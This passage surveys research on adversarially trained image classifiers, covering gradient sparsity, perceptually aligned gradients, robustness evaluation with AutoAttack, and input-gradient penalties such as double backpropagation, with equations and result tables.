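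A penalty on the gradient's size pushes it toward zero, but a network that classifies images has to change its output between the classes. Suppose two classes differ by $\Delta = (1, 0.8, 0.6)$ and a linear score has to change by 1 between them, so that $g \cdot \Delta = 1$. The gradient with the smallest L2 norm is $(0.5, 0.4, 0.3)$, a scaled copy of the difference between the classes. The one with the smallest L1 norm is $(1, 0, 0)$. An L1 penalty counts each unit of gradient equally at every pixel, so it is smallest when the whole gradient is on the pixel that differs most. An L2 penalty counts large entries disproportionately, which favors spreading the gradient across pixels.

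In this example, the L2 solution looks like the difference between the classes but isn't sparse. The L1 solution is sparse but shows only one pixel of that difference. Sparse and image-like gradients are therefore different outcomes, and explaining one doesn't necessarily explain the other.

### Measuring sparsity

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how L-infinity adversarial training affects the sparsity of explanations. Their theorem covers single-layer models with a convex loss, and extends the argument about weak features from Tsipras and colleagues' toy model. It considers a group of features that are independent of the others once the label is known. If $a$ is their average correlation with the label, counted as positive where it agrees with the sign of the weight, one training step changes the size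 of their weights on average by at most

$$c\,(a - \epsilon)$$

where $c$ is never negative. The weights of features weaker than the budget therefore shrink towards zero. The theorem describes a single step of training, not the weights at the end.

To measure sparsity, they used the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Sort the absolute values of the $d$ entries from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(d)}$, and compute

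$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all entries are equally large and $1 - 1/d$ when only one of the $d$ entries is nonzero, which is nearly 1 for an image. Multiplying every entry by the same nonzero number doesn't change the index. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) compared common measures against six properties a sparsity measure should have, and found that only the Gini index has all six.

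Chalasani and colleagues applied the Gini index to Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline image by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. They compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the network's weights, a standard way of making weights sparse. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index relative to an ordinary model, and by how many percentage points it reduced clean accuracy.

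| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (edible or not) | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (spam or not) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The last two rows come from logistic regression, where the gradient is proportional to the weights, so it makes sense that sparse weights work about as well there. Sparse weights barely helped in the deep image networks, where the gradient combines many layers of weights and can be dense even if each layer is sparse.

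Integrated Gradients differs from the plain input gradient, though. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a value of zero regardless of its gradient, so maps of MNIST digits are sparse even without training for sparsity.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured plain gradients of the predicted class's score. Adversarial training raised their Gini index, a measure of sparsity, from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. If the gradient's L1 norm were spread evenly within the top tenth of entries and evenly within the rest, an index of 0.49 would mean that the top tenth held 59% of the norm, and 0.68 would mean that it held 78%. Gaussian noise has an index of about 0.41, so the standard CIFAR-10 network's gradients were only a little sparser than noise.

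These gains came from a large L-infinity budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), and clean accuracy fell by around ten percentage points. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose from 0.51 to 0.53 with a budget of only 1/255.

### From adversarial training to a penalty on the boundary

Neither a one-step theorem for single-layer models nor a first-order approximation shows what adversarial training converges to. A more exact argument begins with the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, and the loss counts its errors. An attacker can cause an error on an example if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if it is correct but lies less than $\epsilon$ from the boundary. The error rate under attack is therefore

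$$P(\text{wrong}) + P(\text{correct, but within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary})$$

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) showed in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that the second term, divided by $\epsilon$, behaves like the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies near it. They call this quantity a nonlocal perimeter. With this loss, adversarial training is exactly ordinary training plus a penalty on the perimeter.

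The shape of the attacker's budget determines how much vulnerable area each unit of boundary length adds. Under L2, the strip of vulnerable points has the same width in every boundary direction. Under L-infinity in two dimensions, the strip is $\sqrt{2}$ times wider along a diagonal boundary than along one parallel to an axis, because the attacker can change both coordinates at once. A boundary parallel to an axis has a gradient with only one nonzero entry.

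For classifiers with continuous outputs, the counterpart of the perimeter is a total variation, which measures how much a function changes over the data. Each example's contribution is the furthest an attacker can push the output towards the wrong label, divided by the attack budget $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this ratio approaches the dual norm of the gradient, which is the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks.

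Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analysed what happens when a network minimises

$$\text{average loss} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f) + \lambda\,R(\theta)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon$ is the total variation and $R$ is weight decay. They proved that, in a certain limit, the trained networks approach (at least along a subsequence) a function that solves

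$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f] \quad \text{among all } f \text{ with the lowest possible risk}$$

Here, risk means the expected loss on the true data distribution, and a Bayes classifier is a function with the lowest risk. The complexity term $[f]$ is the least weight decay with which an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$. Accuracy takes priority because the budget $\epsilon$ goes to zero. When the whole objective is divided by $\epsilon$, any excess risk grows without bound while the other two terms stay finite, so the penalties only decide between equally accurate functions.

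The theorem applies to two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that the data density is positive everywhere in the input region, and that the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden neurons go to infinity while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ go to zero at similar rates, and not too quickly. For example, the network can have $n$ hidden neurons, with $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. The objective matches the original form of adversarial training only for the loss that counts errors, so training with cross-entropy is a related method.

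Two of these assumptions limit what the theorem can explain. The penalties affect the limit only if several functions share the lowest risk. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the network's output, so with a positive density everywhere, at most one function can have the lowest risk. The limit is then that function, whether or not its gradients are sparse, and the penalties can produce sparsity only through the trade-off between loss and penalty at a finite budget. The density assumption also rules out the situation in the manifold account, where many classifiers agree on all the data and differ only away from it, which is probably where real image classifiers have the most freedom.

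Lunk and colleagues illustrated the selection with a two-dimensional dataset in which both labels are equally likely inside a central square, so the best possible accuracy is the same wherever the boundary runs inside it. Standard training produced a boundary that oscillated wildly through the square. Adversarial training with L-infinity attacks and training with the total-variation penalty produced shorter boundaries with long stretches parallel to the axes. Adversarial training with L2 attacks also produced short boundaries, but they were roughly diagonal.

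### How sparse do the gradients get?

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several L-infinity budgets, with five random seeds each. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of entries below fixed thresholds. Both effects appeared even at small budgets, where clean accuracy was comparable to that of standard training. Existing ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

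A smaller L1 norm doesn't prove sparsity, because halving every entry halves the norm and pushes more entries below a threshold without changing the picture. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used the Hoyer measure, which ignores overall size:

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The sparsity measure is 1 for a single nonzero entry and 0 when all entries are equally large. It rose with the training budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a histogram of the ImageNet gradients, very few entries were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means most entries are close to zero.

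The experiment closest to the theorem's setting trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to distinguish frogs from ships. The gradients' Hoyer sparsity measure was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the total-variation penalty. These increases agree with the theory, but Gaussian noise with 3,072 entries would score about 0.21, so even the sparsest of these gradients are not meaningfully sparser than noise.

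### What does sparsity explain?

Sparsity can explain why a robust network's saliency map looks less cluttered, since the remaining entries stand out when most are close to zero. It can't explain why those entries form the outline of a bird, because the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, like the norms, don't depend on where the entries are. Alignment does depend on their positions, but a match with the background increases it as much as a match with the object.

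An L1 penalty favours whichever pixels change the output most for their cost. If every photo of a horse had the same bright watermark in one corner, a gradient concentrated on the watermark would be both sparse and cheap. Where the object itself predicts the class, the penalty may still drop most of it, as in the three-pixel example. Bhusal and colleagues observed that the sparser maps of adversarially trained networks sometimes leave out structurally relevant regions. (Whether such maps stay stable when the input changes slightly is a separate question.)

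The maps may not be specific to the predicted class either. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photo of a hummingbird. These gradients were also sparser and more structured in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard one. One photo is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the visible structure comes from the image rather than from what distinguishes the class.

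The clearest evidence that sparsity and perceptual alignment are different comes from L2-bounded attacks. Their dual norm is also the L2 norm, which does not favour gradients with a few large entries. When Lunk and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against L2 attacks, the L1 norm of the gradients changed, but the Hoyer measure of sparsity stayed about the same and even fell slightly at larger budgets. Yet the gradients of Tsipras and colleagues' L2-trained networks followed the outlines of objects, and in Santurkar and colleagues' horse and zebra task the L2-robust classifier was the one that changed the stripes as intended. Something other than sparsity must therefore produce the recognisable shapes in those pictures. One possible cause is that an L2 penalty tends to make the gradient a scaled copy of the difference between the classes. The gradient in Ilyas and colleagues' model of two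 normal distributions also approaches this form as the budget grows.

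## Does training for aligned gradients make a network robust?

Robust training makes gradients more readable, and the geometric account suggests that training for readable gradients might also make a network robust. If a network's gradient pointed only in directions that change what a picture shows, an attacker following it would have to make such a change.

An adversarially trained network can have aligned gradients and resist attacks, but its resistance could come entirely from the adversarial examples, with the alignment only a side effect. Ganz and colleagues point out that using such a network to test whether aligned gradients cause robustness would be circular. They therefore needed a way to produce aligned gradients from unmodified images. They also ruled out copying gradients from a robust network, because those gradients depend on earlier adversarial training.

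### Pulling each gradient towards a target

Their training objective adds a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1 - \frac{\nabla_x z_c \cdot g_c}{\|\nabla_x z_c\|_2\,\|g_c\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\nabla_x z_c$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$, $g_c$ is a target gradient for that class at the same image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so each class contributes 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The sum includes the wrong classes, so for a photo of a frog, the gradient for "horse" should point toward changes that make the frog more like a horse.

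For a linear classifier, it's easy to see why this should help. Take two images $x_a$ and $x_b$ from different classes, with the decision boundary halfway between them. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the line joining the images, then

$$\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to the boundary} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_a - x_b\|_2\cos\theta$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, aligning the gradient with the line between the classes increased the distance to the boundary from 0.32 to 1, the largest possible.

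The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's size, but in practice it may not be possible to change one without the other. In the same example, the classifier's output has to change by a fixed amount between the classes, which fixes the part of the gradient along the line. The cosine can then improve only if the perpendicular part shrinks, and removing that part entirely shortens the gradient from 3.16 to 1.

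Training for aligned gradients does not guarantee that a deep network will be robust. The extra loss term constrains the gradient only at the training images, so a network could match every target and still have a jagged loss surface a short distance from those images.

Ganz and colleagues first tried the method on points along a line in the plane, with clusters from two classes alternating along it. A standard network and one trained for alignment both classified every test point correctly. Neighbouring clusters were about 45 apart, so an attack with an L2 budget of 15 couldn't move a point into a cluster of the other class. This attack reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0% and the aligned network's to 75.5%. The standard network's decision boundary ran close to the line of data, so the attack could push points across it by moving them off the line.

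### Where do the targets come from?

Nobody knows the correct gradient for a photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three use a representative image $r_c$ of the class and point from the current image towards it, $g_c = r_c - x$:

- **One image:** $r_c$ is an arbitrary training image of the class, the same one every time.
- **Class mean:** $r_c$ is the average of all the training images in the class.
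- **Nearest neighbour:** $r_c$ is the image closest to $x$ in pixel distance, from a limited sample of the class.

The fourth source is a diffusion model. Such a model estimates the score of noisy images, and it can do so for one class or for all images together. Write $\tilde x$ for a noisy version of $x$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid \tilde x) = \frac{p(\tilde x \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(\tilde x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product and the quotient into a sum and a difference. The class frequency $p(c)$ doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears on differentiating with respect to $\tilde x$:

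$$\nabla \log p(c \mid \tilde x) = \nabla \log p(\tilde x \mid c) - \nabla \log p(\tilde x)$$

The target is therefore the conditional score minus the unconditional score. Srinivas and colleagues analysed the same Bayes-optimal gradient, but wrote the unconditional score as a weighted average of class scores.

The formula applies to noisy images, but a classifier takes clean ones as input. Ganz and colleagues assume that the class probabilities for clean and noisy images are roughly equal at a well-chosen noise level. With too much noise, the target has little to do with the particular image, while with too little, the two scores are almost identical and their difference means nothing to a person. Ganz and colleagues chose a level in between, partly by how the targets looked.

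### Why weak attacks can flatter a defence

An earlier study of the same question shows why the choice of attack matters. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained gradients to look like photographs without using a robust teacher. Their GAN-style method, JARN, uses a small adaptor layer to turn the classifier's loss gradient into an image. A discriminator tries to tell this image from a real training image, and the classifier learns to fool the discriminator.

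JARN training made the network's gradients resemble the input images. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the network scored 50.0% under five steps of PGD, while a standard network scored zero. Its accuracy fell to 27.6% under ten steps and 15.5% under twenty, which suggests that a longer attack would lower it further. JARN also adds random noise to its training images, and training with the noise alone gave 44.6% under five steps, so the image-like gradients accounted for little of the 50.0%.

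Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later tested the JARN network and found a robust accuracy of 0.26%. They used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail to change its prediction:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
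- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It never uses a gradient, so a misleading gradient can't stop it.

The second loss is there because the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, as it did after defensive distillation. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large number can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio,

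$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. The multiplier cancels. This can matter a lot. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests kept 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.2% under the full set.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a common test of robustness. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, and an attack designed for a particular defence may reduce its accuracy further.

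JARN's developers checked for misleading gradients by testing it on adversarial examples made on another network. These did less damage than direct attacks, which the developers took as evidence that the robustness was real. However, the check couldn't show that the direct attacks used too few steps. Auto-PGD alone, with 100 steps on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, reduced accuracy to 2.06%.

### How robust were the aligned networks?

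Ganz and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout their main experiments. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned, one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned, class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned, score-based | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
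| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every kind of target gave substantial L2 robustness, even though training used no adversarial examples. A rise in accuracy from 0% to 55% under AutoAttack is hard to explain by a weak attack. Clean accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points. L2 adversarial training was the better defence here, with higher accuracy both on clean images and under attack at the L2 budget.

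The score-based network compared more favourably with the L2 adversarially trained one on attacks that neither had trained against. When the L2 budget was doubled to 1, the score-based network kept 30.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 18.8%. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at the larger budget would reverse this result but lower clean accuracy. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the score-based network's accuracy was only 1.9%.

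The gains over adversarial training were largest in two harder settings. The first was a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10; this kind of network divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The second was STL, a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, where the L-infinity budget was 4/255.

| Training | Transformer: clean | L2 | L-infinity | STL: clean | L2 | L-infinity |
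|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% | 82.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned, class mean | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| Aligned, score-based | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |

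Both settings are unfavourable to adversarial training, which needs a lot of data. They are still good evidence that training for aligned gradients makes a network robust, because the relevant comparison is with standard training. Score-based targets also raised L2 robustness on CIFAR-100 (from 0% to 29%), on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet (from 2% to 25%) and in four other architectures on CIFAR-10.

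Adding the alignment term to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack a little in two tests. With L2 adversarial training, accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% under L2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% under L-infinity attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points. With TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images, accuracy rose from 57.41% to 62.66% under L2 attacks and from 43.54% to 45.78% under L-infinity attacks.

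The baselines in these comparisons look weak, though. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the original TRADES network at nearly the same L-infinity budget, well above the improved figure of 45.78%. They also measured 43.21% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, compared with the 37.59% in the first table. So the alignment term improved an underperforming training run and may add less to a well-tuned one.

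Croce and Hein also tested JEM, the classifier that Grathwohl and colleagues trained to model the density of images. It kept 42.6% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 6.4% at 8/255. This is some independent support for the converse, but it is weaker because JEM's training closely resembles adversarial training.

### Targets from a robust teacher

Two other groups took their target gradients from adversarially trained networks. Their experiments can't show whether training for aligned gradients makes a network robust, but they can show which properties of a good gradient matter.

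Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, separated the gradient's direction from its size. Their method, Interpretation Regularization, minimises

$$L - \lambda_d \cos\left(\nabla_x z_y,\, I(x)\right) + \lambda_m \|\nabla_x z_y\|_2$$

where $I(x)$ is the target and only the correct class $y$ is involved. The last term shrinks the gradient whatever its direction. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from a teacher trained against L2 attacks, with the small values set to zero.

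They also tried maps from a standard network and robust maps with randomly shuffled pixels as control targets. Shuffling preserves a map's values but destroys its spatial structure. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a Wide ResNet under 40 steps of PGD, with a teacher trained at an L2 budget of 80/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2, 80/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
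| Targets from a standard network (SmoothGrad) | 84.39% | 53.84% | 1.84% |
| Robust targets, shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| Robust targets (SmoothGrad) | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |
| The teacher itself | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |

At the small L2 budget, most of the gain appeared even with meaningless targets, so it probably came from shrinking the gradient. The correct direction added 5.5 points. At 8/255, direction accounted for nearly all of the gain. In another experiment on MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of each target's pixels. Robust accuracy fell even though the gradients got smaller, a drop that gradient size alone can't explain.

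Noack and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so their absolute robustness numbers are probably too high. The comparison between shuffled and unshuffled targets should be more reliable, unless the shuffled networks happened to be easier to attack.

*What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) used a robust teacher to pass robustness to a student with a different architecture or task. The teacher's last layer was replaced and the new layer trained on the new task, then the teacher was frozen. The student was trained on ordinary images, with a discriminator trained to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's and a penalty on the squared difference between them.

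With a teacher from Tiny ImageNet, the best CIFAR-10 student had 88.7% clean accuracy. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 45.1% under 20 steps of PGD and 43.0% under 100 steps. An adversarially trained network scored 87.3%, 45.9% and 45.3% on the same three measures. The student's accuracy levelled off as the attack got longer, which suggests that its robustness doesn't depend on the attack being short.

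Other students in the same paper are less convincing. One, which used a learned layer to enlarge its images for the teacher, fell from 58.8% accuracy under a 5-step attack to 18.7% under 100 steps. Another had a teacher trained on handwritten digits. A digit network adapted to CIFAR-10 in the same way classified only 33.4% of clean images correctly and almost none under attack, yet the student appeared to reach 43.5% under 20 steps. The student's accuracy had fallen by 13 points between 10 and 20 steps, and the paper reports no attack longer than 20 steps for it. Given the JARN result, I expect its accuracy would be much lower under AutoAttack.

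### Is the alignment doing the work?

Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye. They ran large targeted attacks on test images and checked whether features of the target class appeared. When they increased $\lambda$, these features became clearer and robust accuracy rose. But both effects came from the same change to the training objective, so the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

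The transformer results also show that a network can have visibly aligned gradients and still have very little robustness. Transformers trained with the three simpler targets produced more recognisable changes than the standard transformer did, but their L2 robust accuracy was only 14% to 15%, and their accuracy under an L-infinity attack was close to zero.

Numerical measures may show less alignment than the pictures suggest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs a network assigns to one concept. The overlap rose with robustness, but only from chance level to slightly above it. This measure doesn't use input gradients, so it doesn't directly test these experiments, but the result is a reason to measure alignment numerically as well as judge it by eye.

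The score-based targets also give the classifier some of what a diffusion model has learned about how images in each class look. The transformer's clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.8%, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect on a flexible network with little data. Some of the robustness could come from the added information about the classes, whether or not the gradients look meaningful to people.

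That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-image targets contain almost no such knowledge. They use a single arbitrary photo per class and still gave the ResNet-18 an L2 robust accuracy of 46.6%. A simple calculation suggests why. The function

$$z_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_c\|_2^2$$

has exactly the gradient $r_c - x$. A classifier with these scores picks the class whose representative image is closest, and the difference between any two of its scores is linear in $x$. So the one-image and class-mean targets pull the network towards a very smooth classifier. The real network can't have become one, since comparing pixels with ten fixed pictures would never reach 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but even a partial pull in that direction should make its gradients vary less from one image to the next.

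On this reading, the benefit may come more from targets that change slowly and consistently across images than from targets that are recognisable. The shuffled maps of Noack and colleagues don't settle this, because more shuffling made the targets harder for the networks to match as well as changing how they looked. A better control would represent each class with one fixed image of random noise. If those images worked as well as recognisable photos, perceptual alignment would not be the cause of the benefit.

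The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. JARN's gradients resembled the input image, which is close to the first meaning in Srinivas and colleagues' list, and the network had almost no robustness. Ganz and colleagues trained gradients to show how to reach each class, which is closer to the second meaning, and their networks became robust on every dataset they tried. This difference makes sense because a gradient can reproduce a photo of a frog without showing what separates frogs from horses. But the two training methods are quite different, so the choice of target may not be the only reason for the gap.

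Later work has mostly taken the positive result as established. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites it as evidence that robustness and aligned gradients each lead to the other, and describes a possible drawback. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct its training images. Earlier experiments had found networks more vulnerable to this when their loss gradients aligned better with the data manifold, so perceptually aligned gradients may also help an attacker see what a class looks like.

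## Does shrinking the input gradient give both robustness and readable gradients?

A gradient-norm penalty needs no targets, whereas training for aligned gradients needs one for every image and class. The penalty is also much older than the interest in adversarial examples.

### Double backpropagation

In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun wanted networks to do better on characters they had not seen in training. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output much, so they added a term to the training error that depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they reported significant gains with several architectures and test sets. The method also produced smaller weights, which kept the neurons in their linear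 range more of the time.

Ross and Doshi-Velez took up the idea in 2017 as a defence against attacks. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \left[L(x_n, y_n; \theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x_n, y_n; \theta)\|_2^2\right]$$

For each batch, a first backward pass gives the input gradient $g$. The squared length of $g$ also depends on the parameters, so a second backward pass differentiates it, working back through all the steps that produced $g$:

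$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_2^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

The matrix in brackets contains a second derivative of the loss for every pixel-parameter pair. The software never builds the full matrix, but it has to store the first backward pass to differentiate it. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with a one-step attack roughly tripled it.

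For a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$, the loss gradient has length $(1-p_y)\|w\|_2$, so training can reduce it by shrinking the weights or by making the classifier more confident. At an image a distance of 2 from the decision boundary, the gradient has length 0.12 when the weights have length 1. Making the weights five times longer reduces this to 0.0002 without moving the boundary. At an image only 0.1 from the boundary, the same change raises the gradient's length from 0.48 to 1.89. Images near the boundary therefore stop the network from lowering the penalty through overconfidence.

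### The 2017 experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, converted to greyscale). They compared standard training, defensive distillation, adversarial training and the gradient penalty. Their adversarial training averaged the loss on clean images and the loss on one-step adversarial examples with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on adversarial examples made for another network, among values that kept clean accuracy at 97% or more of its usual level.

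The experiments measured accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and under a targeted version that takes one step towards a chosen wrong label. Each network was tested on adversarial examples made for each of the four networks, to cover both direct and transferred attacks.

The penalised networks resisted transferred adversarial examples best when the perturbations were large, while adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to 0.3, the perturbation size used in training. On transferred examples, distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse. Combining the penalty with adversarial training on SVHN gave the best results against direct attacks and against most transferred ones.

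Direct attacks on the penalised networks were more successful, and the resulting examples also fooled all the other networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged this apparent weakness, but in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), Ross gives a more favourable summary, describing robustness to both direct and transferred attacks as comparable to or better than that from adversarial training.

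That comparison is less convincing now, because both the attacks and the rival defence used a single step. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks, and at one point it had 52% accuracy under that attack but only 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD. Nobody seems to have run newer attacks on the 2017 networks themselves. But in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) judged that gradient penalties had so far not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

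### What people made of the perturbed digits

Accuracy was a poor measure for some attacks because the perturbed images had started to look like the target digit. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore ran a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 perturbed digits without their original labels and entered the two labels a reasonable classifier would most likely give, or "N/A" if no label seemed plausible.

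The MNIST images came from an attack that repeatedly changes the one or two pixels that most help the target class. The SVHN images came from a repeated version of the targeted gradient attack. Every image had fooled the network it was made for.

| Participants' answers | Standard network | Distilled network | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
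| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person listed the target label or found the image unrecognisable, so mistakes caused by ruining the digit also counted as reasonable. The differences in this measure between the penalised and standard networks had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In written comments on a set of MNIST examples, participants described many of the penalised network's digits as fairly convincing and said the other two networks seemed easy to fool with noise.

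The study left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show that the penalty gives more readable perturbations than adversarial training does. Its networks were also trained for less time and with a slightly different penalty, based on how far the prediction is from complete uncertainty, so participants weren't judging the same networks that were tested for accuracy.

### When does the penalty match adversarial training?

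For small perturbations, the worst rise in the loss is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this to show that the two kinds of training agree to first order. If adversarial training averages the clean and attacked losses, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[L(x) + L(x+\delta)\right] \approx L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_q$$

The match held in their CIFAR-10 experiments, at least at the small budget they used. Networks trained with a gradient penalty, one-step attacks or seven-step PGD all had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising the L1 norm rather than the L2 norm also made little difference, because the average L1 norm stayed proportional to the average L2 norm whatever the training method. There was therefore little sign of the extra sparsity that an L1 penalty should favour in theory.

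The formula above contains the norm itself, while Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised its square. Finlay and Oberman derived the squared version from an attacker with no fixed budget, who pays $t^2/(2\tau)$ for a perturbation of length $t$. If the gradient has dual norm $G$ and the loss is linear, the attacker gains $tG$, so the best length is $\tau G$ and the net gain is $\tau G^2/2$. Now let the loss curve upwards by at most $\kappa$. The attacker can gain up to $\kappa t^2/2$ more, and the bound on the net gain becomes

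$$\frac{\tau}{2(1-\tau\kappa)}\,G^2, \qquad \tau < \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

When $\tau\kappa = 0.9$, the bound is ten times the value from the linear approximation. As $\tau$ approaches $1/\kappa$, the bound grows without limit, so a small gradient no longer guarantees anything.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their slope can also jump. Suppose the loss along some direction has a slope of 0.1 for the first 0.005 and a slope of 50 after that. The squared penalty at the clean image is only 0.01, but a perturbation of 0.025 raises the loss by about 1.

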